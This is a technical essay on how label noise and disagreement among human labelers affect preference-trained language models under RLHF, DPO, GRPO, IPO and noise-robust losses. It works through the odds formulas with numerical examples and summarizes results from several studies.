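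### A reference model with its own preference

So far the reference model has been neutral between A and B. To see what happens otherwise, take the logarithm of the odds formula:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Label noise shrinks only the second term, which moves the policy toward the reference model. This is the same as moving it toward randomness only if the reference model is undecided. If the labels were pure noise, the second term would be zero and the optimal policy would be the reference model, however strongly that model favored one response.

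Suppose the reference model favors B by 35,000 to 1, again with $\beta = 0.1$. Training on the noisy labels almost exactly cancels that preference, so the policy chooses between A and B at random with nearly even odds. Training on the clean labels gives odds of about 100,000 to 1 for A. If the reference model instead favors B by a million to 1, the noisily trained policy still favors B, by 29 to 1, while the cleanly trained one favors A by about 3,500 to 1. In this second case, noise changes which answer users usually get, but both policies answer fairly consistently.

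Reference odds this extreme are common between complete answers. Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities the reference model gave them. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suggest that length may be a reason. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially as the answer grows. If each extra token has a probability of one half, fifteen of them make an answer about 33,000 times less probable, which is nearly enough to cancel a 74/26 majority at $\beta = 0.1$.

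These ratios compare two exact strings, but users care more about what an answer says than how it is worded. If every wording of A gets one reward and every wording of B gets another, the formula also holds for the total probabilities of the two groups. A long answer usually has many more possible wordings than a short one, which offsets the low probability of each wording. The reference odds between two kinds of answer can therefore be much closer to even than the odds between two strings.

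### Training that stops short of the optimum

Real training runs often end far from the optimum. Chen and colleagues tested this with *ranking accuracy*, the share of answer pairs in which a model assigns the answer most labelers preferred a probability at least as high as the other answer's. They used the odds formula to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would produce, then measured the accuracy of four released models on the AlpacaFarm validation data. For a mid-range $\beta$, the calculated accuracy was 93% to 99%, but the models, which included Llama-2-7B-Chat and the DPO-trained Zephyr-7B, scored 40% to 42%. Longer answers have lower probabilities, but adjusting for length raised the scores only to 53% or 54%.

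They then used DPO to train three models on HH-RLHF and followed individual pairs. In the Pythia 2.8B run they describe in detail, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had switched to the right order when validation loss was lowest. Loss can fall a long way without a switch because it depends on the margin, which measures change from the reference model, while ranking depends on the final odds. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by 35,000 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.30 before the chosen answer becomes more probable. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) add in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not throughout training.

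Odds such as 3.5 billion to 1 are therefore a limit that training approaches, and real models may be much less decisive. This makes label noise easier to see. For a single pair under DPO, the average push on the margin $m$ is proportional to $q - \sigma(\beta m)$. At the start of training, the margin is zero and this equals $q - \tfrac12$, which is 0.40 for the clean labels and 0.24 for the noisy ones. The margin therefore grows 60% as fast at first with the noisy labels as with the clean ones.

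Suppose both runs start from a reference model with even odds and stop when the clean run reaches 9 to 1, far below its optimum of 3.5 billion to 1. The noisy run will have reached only about 3.7 to 1, and will give B in 21% of samples instead of 10%. This calculation considers a single pair, while a real model learns from many at once. Still, it shows that noise at small $\beta$ seems harmless only if training runs long enough.

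### More than two answers

Slocum and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds for every pair, the formula extends to longer lists by replacing the share who prefer A to B with the share who would pick each answer as the best of all. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, with four options that receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If the reference model gives each option the same probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would choose the leading option about 99.996% of the time, although 45% of people prefer something else.

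In open-ended writing, where many answers are acceptable, label noise could increase variety even at a small $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has 35,000 alternatives to A, each as probable as A under the reference model, and labelers prefer A to each one 74% of the time. After training, each alternative is 35,000 times less probable than A, but together they are as probable as A, so the policy gives A only half the time. With clean 90/10 splits, it would give A in 99.999% of samples.

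If the splits don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted scores can rank two answers against the majority's preference, and the policy can amplify that ranking. In the earlier three-answer example, 60% of labelers preferred A to B, but the fitted scores predicted that only 42% would. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that makes A and B equally likely, the trained policy favors B over A by about 21 to 1. Halpern and colleagues also point out that near-copies of an answer in the comparison data can change the scores, so the policy may depend on how many paraphrases the developers happened to sample.

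Many developers remove the split before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, prominent systems often reduce several people's labels to the majority label. If enough people vote, a 90/10 split and a 74/26 split then produce the same label, so the data no longer distinguish clean labels from noisy ones.

### How reward normalization can undo the effect of noise

The standard optimum depends on the rewards only through $r/\beta$. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$, as Xiao and colleagues note. In the running example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.048 would offset the noise and restore the odds to 3.5 billion to 1. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error could make this correction without knowing the flip rate.

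Software can make this adjustment automatically. Some implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, divide rewards by their standard deviation over a large batch of answers. If noise has roughly halved the reward gaps throughout the data, it has also roughly halved the standard deviation, so the division restores the gaps. The restoration is imperfect because flipped labels shrink large gaps more than small ones. A flip rate of 20% leaves 48% of the gap for a 90/10 split and 59% for a 60/40 split. Subtracting the average reward has no effect on the odds, since it leaves the gap between A and B unchanged.

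For the correction to work, the code also has to rescale the rewards before it subtracts the KL penalty. Rescaling after the subtraction multiplies the rewards and the penalty by the same factor, which leaves the optimum unchanged.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, goes further by normalizing rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has six copies of A and two of B. With clean labels, A's reward is 2.20 higher than B's, and with noisy labels it is 1.05 higher. After normalization, each A scores +0.58 and each B scores −1.73 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

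Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where this process settles. For two answers with fixed rewards, the result depends on which answer scores higher, on $\beta$ and on the reference model, but not on the size of the reward gap. Their formula for very large groups gives these figures for an even reference and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Split in the labels | B's share, standard RLHF | B's share, GRPO |
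|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 400 |
| 74/26 | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 51/49 | 40% | 1 in 400 |

GRPO's optimum is less extreme for a clear majority because its penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped, which rises more steeply as an answer's probability approaches zero. For a near-tie, GRPO favors the majority answer much more strongly than standard RLHF does. Even $\beta = 1$ no longer reproduces the labelers' split, since A gets 85% of samples whatever the size of its majority. Noise affects the outcome only if it reverses the order of the two rewards.

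In practice the coefficient is often smaller than 0.1. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of 0.04 in TRL, a widely used training library. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, treats 0.04 as a strong penalty, and *ARMOR* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. At 0.001, the large-group formula limits B to about one sample in a million. These coefficients can't be compared directly with those in standard RLHF, because GRPO rescales the rewards.

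Developers can keep the effect of a split among labelers by changing the algorithm. Vojnovic and Yun show that if GRPO only subtracts the average from each reward and uses the ordinary KL penalty, its optimum resembles that of standard RLHF. The size of the reward gap then affects the model's odds, so noise that shrinks the gap affects them too.

Noise in the rewards during this last stage of training also carries through to the trained model's odds. A fixed reward model gives A the higher score every time, but a system that asked a randomly chosen labeler to compare each pair of answers would sometimes favor B. With groups of two answers and $\beta = 0.1$, Vojnovic and Yun's formula implies that the trained model produces B in 4.8% of samples if A always wins, 5.9% if A wins 90% of comparisons, and 9.3% if it wins 74%.

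## Whether reward models register how divided labelers were

The odds formula takes the labelers' split as its input, but a reward model has to infer that split from recorded labels, often only one per pair. If the model makes every reward gap too large by the same factor, a developer can compensate by raising $\beta$, but no choice of $\beta$ will help if the gaps are at least as large on pairs that divide labelers as on pairs where they agree.

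### One label per pair

Suppose 80% of labelers prefer A to B. If the dataset has a single label for this pair, it shows 100% support for one answer, and that answer is B one time in five. Adding labels helps slowly, since four labels all agree 41% of the time and ten labels all agree 11% of the time.

Azar and colleagues showed that a recorded share of 100% implies an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy never gives the rejected answer, whatever the KL coefficient. The KL penalty can't prevent this because an infinite reward gap outweighs any finite penalty, and the penalty is finite even for a policy that always answers A. It is $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(A))$, or $0.69\beta$ if the reference policy gives A half the time.

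Small errors in the recorded share also matter more when labelers are nearly unanimous. Raising that share from 98% to 99% widens the gap about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

Real reward models don't learn infinite gaps. With one label for A, the gradient that widens the gap $\Delta$ has size $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.05 when the gap reaches 3. After that, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so doubling the training time adds only about 0.7. Developers also regularize reward models, which limits the gaps further. And because one network scores every pair, opposing labels on similar pairs partly cancel.

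Azar and colleagues call this underfitting and consider it crucial to RLHF, because a finite reward gap lets the KL penalty still constrain the policy. They expect DPO to overfit more because it has no separate reward model to underfit. They propose a different loss, IPO, whose target stays finite even when all labels agree.

RLHF and DPO may differ less than this suggests. DPO's loss has the same shape, with $\beta$ times the margin in place of the gap, so its gradient also shrinks as the margin grows. If a reward model and a DPO run both stop at a fitted probability of 95%, they imply the same policy odds. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping also limits overfitting in DPO, and the DPO runs that Chen and colleagues followed ended far from the optimum. RLHF's advantage is that a developer can stop training the reward model early and still train the policy for as long as necessary.

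### Recovering a split from similar pairs

A reward model can learn that labelers were split even from single labels if it pools them across similar pairs. If a thousand similar pairs have one label each and 80% of the labels favor the longer answer, a network that can't memorize individual labels does best by predicting an 80% chance that a labeler prefers the longer answer in each pair.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on AI judges, language models that compare two answers. Each judge gave a probability $p$ that the second answer was better and earned a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the label favored the second answer and 0 if it didn't. A judge earns the most on average by reporting the share of labels that favor the second answer. If 80% do, answering 0.8 earns 0.84 on average, while answering 1 earns 0.80.

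Li and colleagues spent the same labeling budget in two ways. They trained one set of judges by reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each, and another by imitation on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. For Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the mean squared error in the predicted split was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten. They attribute the lower error to the wider variety of prompts, although the training methods also differed.

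This is the best evidence that single labels can be enough, but an error of 0.076 still means a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. The targets were averages of ten votes, and their sampling noise explains at most 0.025 of the error. The labels also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. When Li and colleagues used human labels, they measured agreement with the majority of three experts, so they didn't test whether the judges could recover a split among people.

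Much of the original error was general overconfidence. Dividing all the untuned Gemma judge's log-odds by one fitted constant reduced its error from 0.116 to 0.084, lower than the error after training on ten labels per pair. For a reward model, the same correction is equivalent to raising $\beta$.

A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent some splits among labelers. Raheja and Pochhi note that preferences can form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts a 50/50 split on each pair, which overstates how divided the labelers are.

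### Predictions on agreed and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues, who traced most disagreement to differences in taste and unclear prompts, also tested whether reward models reflect that disagreement. For each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained two versions of a Bradley-Terry reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One used only the majority label for each pair, and the other used every annotator's label as a separate example. They then sorted 500 held-out pairs from each dataset by how much the annotators had agreed.

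The table shows the average probability that the models gave to whichever answer they scored higher, so the lowest possible value is 50%.

| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

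The models predicted weaker preferences on ties than on clear wins. Training on all labels made the predictions less extreme for both kinds of pair. In MultiPref, it roughly halved the log-odds implied by these averages for both clear wins and ties, which has about the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$. In HelpSteer2, it reduced them by only 14% for clear wins and 25% for ties.

The models scored divided pairs much like agreed ones, even after training on all labels. The researchers also trained regression models, which predict the 1-to-5 helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. With combined labels, the average gap between the two answers' predicted scores was 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 0.86 on ties. It was 1.22 on all divided pairs and 1.34 on strongly divided ones, where at least one annotator significantly preferred each answer, so stronger disagreement didn't bring a smaller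 gap.

Larger released models were also decisive. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, and 76% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, a prediction of 76% produces policy odds of about 100,000 to 1. Skywork's training data included HelpSteer2, whose public version leaves out the samples with the most disagreement.

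### Detecting division from the gap

If reward models registered division, a small gap between the rewards for two responses would indicate that labelers disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested this using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen strongly divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The Bradley-Terry and regression models scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

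These scores don't show that the gaps point the wrong way. Strongly divided pairs make up 11% of MultiPref, or about 55 in a sample of 500, so chance alone would typically move the score by about 0.04. The sorting is also unreliable, because with four annotators per pair, a pair that divides the population 80/20 looks unanimous 41% of the time. Such errors pull any detector's score toward 0.5. But other models did better on the same pairs, so the data contained a signal that ordinary reward models missed.

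### Predicting a mean and a variance

A single score per answer can't distinguish indifference from polarization, because an even split gives a gap of zero in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts two numbers for each answer, a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. An annotator's reward for the answer is then a draw from a normal distribution, and the difference between two answers is also normal:

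$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for annotators judging similar answers alike. During training, it equals the share of annotators who called the pair a tie multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1.

Fixed cutoffs turn the difference into a label. Anything between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. Two pairs with the same mean difference of zero can then produce very different labels:

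| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, each way | Significant preference, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 79% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 23% |

The loss is the KL divergence between the model's predicted percentages and the annotators' labels. If annotators split into two firm camps, the model can reduce its loss only by predicting a larger spread.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier trained a mean-and-variance model with a simpler loss, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

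$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

This loss uses only which answer won, so it depends only on the ratio of the mean difference to the spread. A small difference with little spread and a large difference with a lot of spread can fit a 60/40 split equally well. Labels that record ties and strength of preference distinguish the two cases, because the cutoffs between these labels fix the scale.

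Zhang and colleagues compared the models on how often they gave the higher score to the answer an annotator preferred and on how well they detected pairs of answers that strongly divided annotators. The mean-and-variance models detect these pairs by taking the gap between the two answers' mean scores and subtracting a tuned multiple of their standard deviations, with a low result signaling division.

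| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, simpler loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over 1-to-5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

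The new loss improved detection without reducing accuracy. The classifier, which predicts what share of annotators will give each score, was the best detector on HelpSteer2. It flags answers likely to get a 1 from some people and a 5 from others. But its score of 0.648 means it ranks a strongly divided pair above another pair only about 65% of the time.

A normal distribution has one peak, so it poorly describes labelers who split into two opposing groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can predict distributions with several peaks. The model did so more often on examples where human ratings were more divided. This supports the finding that the text of a prompt and its answers carries some information about disagreement.

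Annotators' scores can differ even when they agree about quality, because one annotator's 60 out of 100 may mean the same as another's 80. *PEBS* (2026) points out that annotators use a 0-to-100 scale differently, so a model fitted to pooled ratings describes an average rater who matches no actual person.

Predicting the variance also doesn't change the policy unless a developer adds a rule that uses it, because RLHF maximizes average reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing pairs that divided labelers or treating them differently during training. They used their classifier to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by AI judges, but left training language models with reward models that predict variance to future work.

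### Scores and average human ratings

The gap might still track people's average opinion, even where they disagree. To study this, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually many human judgments per item in *Artificial Hivemind*. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and another 25 compared each of 500 pairs. The team then measured how well six reward models and four AI judges tracked the average human rating, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

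Across all 750 answers, the average correlation was 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for AI judges. On the 30 answers with the most varied ratings, these averages fell to −0.07 and 0.07, respectively. Comparisons between pairs showed a similar drop when limited to the 65% of pairs with the most disagreement. The correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17 for the best reward model and from 0.24 to 0.03 for GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality.

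Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are less well calibrated to human ratings where annotators disagree, and say this holds across several measures of disagreement. However, when they ranked answers by the share of annotators outside the majority, reward models had a slightly higher correlation on the 30 most disputed answers (0.38) than on the full set.

Any scorer would probably also show some of this drop. When people split evenly between two answers, the average difference in their preferences is close to zero, so disputed pairs mostly have small differences, which are harder to rank than large ones. A reward model that correctly gave divided pairs smaller score gaps could show the same drop, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps. The study shows that scores predict average opinion poorly on many disputed pairs, but it can't show whether reward models give those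 pairs score gaps that are too large.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an AI judge, which picked a winner about as often when labelers disagreed about a pair of answers as when they agreed. Where people disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If a developer trains on one such verdict per pair, the training data won't show that people disagreed.

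### How much of the division reaches the policy

The score gaps from the HelpSteer2 regression model give a rough idea of how labeler disagreement would affect a policy. The average gap was about 15% smaller on strongly divided pairs than on agreed ones. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the policy's log-odds would also be about 15% smaller. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would give the lower-scoring answer once in 6.6 million samples for a typical agreed pair and once in 660,000 for a typical strongly divided one. If the reward model had exactly matched a 60/40 split among labelers, that answer would appear in 1.7% of samples.

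Errors spread evenly across a dataset are more likely to affect the policy. If a reward model is trained on all the labels, random flips can shrink the reward gaps between responses throughout the dataset, much as including dissenting labels did for the MultiPref models. Majority voting removes much of this effect. Noisy labels can therefore make the policy somewhat less decisive overall, while leaving it almost as decisive on prompts that divide people as on those where they agree.

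## What happens when the training loss assumes noise

A developer who expects some labels to be wrong can build an error rate into the training loss. This can make the model more or less decisive, depending on the loss. In the running example, 74% of labels favor answer A. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that favors neither answer, the optimal odds for A under ordinary DPO are about 35,000 to 1. If the developer assumes that 20% of labels are wrong, one correction lowers those odds to 375 to 1 and another raises them to 3.5 billion to 1.

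### Two corrections with opposite effects

Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the assumed noise rate, which may differ from the real flip rate. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed *conservative DPO* in 2023. It uses label smoothing, a general technique that treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. Write $L(A)$ for the DPO loss on a label that favors A and $L(B)$ for the loss on one that favors B. When a label favors A, conservative DPO uses

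$$(1-\hat\varepsilon)\,L(A) + \hat\varepsilon\,L(B).$$

At an assumed rate of 20%, a label for A counts as 0.8 votes for A and 0.2 votes for B.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead and rescale the result:

$$\frac{(1-\hat\varepsilon)\,L(A) - \hat\varepsilon\,L(B)}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}$$

A label for A now counts as 1.33 votes for A and −0.33 votes for B, and the negative votes cancel the flipped labels on average. If a labeler prefers A, the label is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The labeler therefore contributes an average of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 vote for A and 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0 votes for B. The average loss is then the same as DPO's on clean labels, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call the loss unbiased.

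Adding up the votes gives each loss a target, the preference probability at which it is lowest. If a share $q$ of the recorded labels favors A, the targets are:

$$\text{DPO: } q \qquad \text{conservative: } \hat\varepsilon + (1-2\hat\varepsilon)\,q \qquad \text{robust: } \frac{q-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}$$

For $q = 0.74$ and $\hat\varepsilon = 0.2$, these are 74%, 64.4% and 90%. Raising the odds for each to the power $1/\beta$, which is 10 here, gives 35,000, 375 and 3.5 billion.

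The robust target reverses the flip formula, so it recovers the true 90/10 split when the assumed flip rate is right. The conservative target applies the formula a second time, as if another 20% of the already noisy labels had been flipped. The original noise moves the split from 90/10 to 74/26, and the conservative target moves it further, to 64.4/35.6.

Conservative DPO makes more sense for a model that treats every pair separately than for one that pools labels from similar pairs. Suppose everyone would agree on which of two answers, A or B, is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one before labeling. If labels are wrong 20% of the time, a single label for A leaves an 80% chance that A is better, which is also the conservative target for that label. But when a model pools labels from similar pairs, the mistaken labels already shift its prediction toward the other answer,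 and smoothing counts those mistakes again.

### Losses with a fixed target margin

IPO, the loss that Azar and colleagues proposed to prevent overfitting, assumes no noise rate. It replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared distance from a fixed margin. Let $m$ be the margin of A over B, and let $\tau$ be the KL coefficient. A label for A gives the loss $(m - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$, and a label for B gives $(m + \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$. The average over a share $q$ of labels for A is lowest at

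$$m = \frac{2q-1}{2\tau}.$$

At $\tau = 0.1$ with an even reference, the 74/26 split gives a margin of 2.4, or odds of about 11 to 1, while the clean 90/10 split gives a margin of 4, or odds of about 55 to 1. Under IPO, the noise therefore raises B's share of samples from 1.8% to 8.3%, at a coefficient where it has no visible effect under DPO. The odds stay this moderate only if the coefficient is large enough. At $\tau = 0.01$, the noisy split gives odds of about 26 billion to 1.

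A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies $2q-1$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, whatever the true split was. Under IPO, uniform flips therefore shrink every margin by the same factor, and a developer could exactly undo a 20% flip rate by lowering $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.06. Under DPO, no single change to $\beta$ can undo the flips, because they shrink large margins more than small ones.

Some of the experiments below also include SLiC, whose preference loss is $\max(0,\, 1-\beta m)$ for a label that favors A. If most but not all labels favor A, the average loss is lowest at $\beta m = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal odds are therefore about 22,000 to 1, whether the labels split 51/49 or 90/10. Uniform flips don't change SLiC's optimum unless they reverse the majority.

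### Pairs with a single label

The targets above assume that the model pools enough labels to see a split. If it fits each pair separately, a single label looks like a 100/0 split, and DPO's margin grows without limit. The strength of each label's push on the margin shows what the corrected losses do. Let $s = \sigma(\beta m)$ be the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice. DPO pushes the margin up with weight $1-s$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the conservative weight is smaller by $\hat\varepsilon$ and that the robust weight is larger by $\hat\varepsilon/(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$. At an assumed rate of 20%, the weights are:

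| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Conservative DPO | DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| 50% (start of training) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 95% | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Conservative DPO stops at 80% and pulls the margin back if it goes further. The margin there is

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\hat\varepsilon}{\hat\varepsilon},$$

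or about 13.9 at $\beta = 0.1$. With an even reference, those are odds of a million to one. Conservative DPO therefore prevents an infinite margin without preventing near-certainty. IPO's margin for a single label is 5 at $\tau = 0.1$, which gives odds of 148 to 1.

Robust DPO's push on the margin never falls below 0.33, so its margin grows in proportion to training time, while DPO's grows only with the logarithm of training time. On a single label, the robust loss has no minimum, because the subtracted term keeps growing without limit as the margin widens. The guarantees that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove for the method assume bounded policy parameters, which rules out a margin that grows without limit.

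Azar and colleagues demonstrated this in toy experiments with few labels. They labeled each pair of three possible answers once, so that the labels formed a consistent ranking, and trained for 18,000 steps. DPO converged to always giving the top answer at every value of $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when $\tau$ was large. The policies were tables of three probabilities, so the experiments leave out the pooling across similar prompts that happens in a language model.

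When labels pool, the average push is the target minus $s$. For the 74/26 split, it starts at 0.144 under conservative DPO, 0.24 under DPO and 0.40 under robust DPO, the same as DPO on clean labels. These differences matter when training stops early. In the earlier example, training stopped when a run on clean labels had reached odds of 9 to 1 and the noisy DPO run had reached 3.7 to 1. At that point, robust DPO would also have reached 9 to 1, while conservative DPO would have reached only 2.2 to 1 and would give B in 31% of samples.

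The choice of optimizer could remove much of that early difference. At the start of training, the gradients of the three losses differ only by a constant factor. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each update by the gradient's recent size, which would cancel that factor. The losses would then affect training differently only as the margins grew.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

Developers rarely know the flip rate. Suppose again that 74% of labels favor A, and vary the assumption. With an even reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the targets and odds for A are:

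| Assumed noise rate | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74%, or 35,000 to 1 | 74%, or 35,000 to 1 |
| 10% | 69.2%, or 3,300 to 1 | 80%, or 1 million to 1 |
| 20% | 64.4%, or 375 to 1 | 90%, or 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 30% | 59.6%, or 49 to 1 | No finite odds |
| 40% | 54.8%, or 7 to 1 | No finite odds |

Robust DPO corrects only part of the noise when the assumed noise rate is too low, and it exaggerates the majority when the rate is too high. At an assumed rate of 26% or more, the formula gives a target of 100% or more, which no policy can reach, so the margin grows without limit. Conservative DPO doesn't have this problem, because a higher assumed rate only moves its target closer to 50/50.

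The corrections also differ in how they treat sincere disagreement. If the 26 votes for B in every 100 all came from people who really prefer B, the right flip rate would be zero. If the developer assumed 20% instead, robust DPO would treat most of those people as mistaken, while conservative DPO would give their answer more weight than their share of the votes justifies. The developer can't tell from anonymous single labels which mistake is being made.

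Robust DPO also needs more data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive error bounds for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. Under these bounds, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many samples to match the accuracy of DPO on clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

### The same target with a weaker push

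Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reach the robust target by a different route. They work out what a noisily trained policy would look like in terms of a clean one and substitute this into the DPO loss. With $a = \hat\varepsilon/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$, the result is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\beta m} + a}{e^{\beta m} + 1}.$$

Up to a constant, this is the negative logarithm of $(1-\hat\varepsilon)\,s + \hat\varepsilon\,(1-s)$, the probability of the observed label if the model were right about people and labels flipped at the assumed rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues start from the same expression and reject it as biased, but the two papers use "biased" differently. The average value of this loss differs from DPO's on clean labels, but its lowest point is at $(q-\hat\varepsilon)/(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$, the same target as robust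 DPO's.

The new loss differs from DPO in how much weight it gives each label. At an assumed noise rate of 20%, the weight is 0.30 when the model is undecided, 0.04 when the model gives the recorded choice a 95% probability, and only 0.12 when it gives that choice 5%. DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict a confident model, which are often the flipped ones, while the new loss gives them little. The drawback is that a model that starts out confidently wrong will also learn slowly from correct labels.

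Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still finds the right optimum if the developer assumes too much noise, and they recommend setting the assumed noise rate high. The proof assumes that the true preference on every pair is 100/0 and that labels differ only because of random flips, so the right optimum is an infinite margin. A high rate is risky where labelers truly disagree. If people are divided 90/10, an assumed rate above 26% would also produce an infinite margin, and the optimal policy would no longer reflect the minority's preference.

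In a toy test that illustrates the proof, they trained on one pair with a 100/0 preference and flipped 20% or 40% of the labels. With the ordinary loss, the preference probability converged to 80% or 60%, respectively, as the formulas predict. The new loss stayed robust to both flip rates when the assumed rate was 40%.

### Movie reviews with 40% of labels flipped

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on a task where they could control the label noise. GPT-2-large, a small language model fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, continued the first 20 tokens of real reviews, with the goal of producing a positive review. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The team generated four continuations per opening, paired them, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They first labeled the higher-scoring continuation in each pair as preferred, then flipped each label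 with probability 0.4, so all the noise came from the flips. They trained the policies for 1,000 steps on 10,000 pairs.

They applied the same corrections to reward models, then ran reinforcement learning with PPO. The table gives the final scores. Its last column shows the largest standard deviation possible for each average, assuming scores run from 0 to 1, as the results suggest.

| Method | Average reward | Standard deviation | Largest possible |
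|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| IPO | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SLiC | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| PPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| PPO | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Conservative PPO | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Robust PPO | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The direct methods rank in the order their targets predict, except for a near-tie at the bottom. If the assumed noise rate was also 40%, the 60/40 split in the labels gives targets of 60% for DPO, 52% for conservative DPO and 100% for robust DPO. With $\beta$ and $\tau$ at 0.1, the optimal odds would be unlimited for robust DPO, 22,000 to 1 for SLiC, 58 to 1 for DPO, 2.7 to 1 for IPO and 2.2 to 1 for conservative DPO. The actual coefficients may have differed, and training may have stopped well before these optima.

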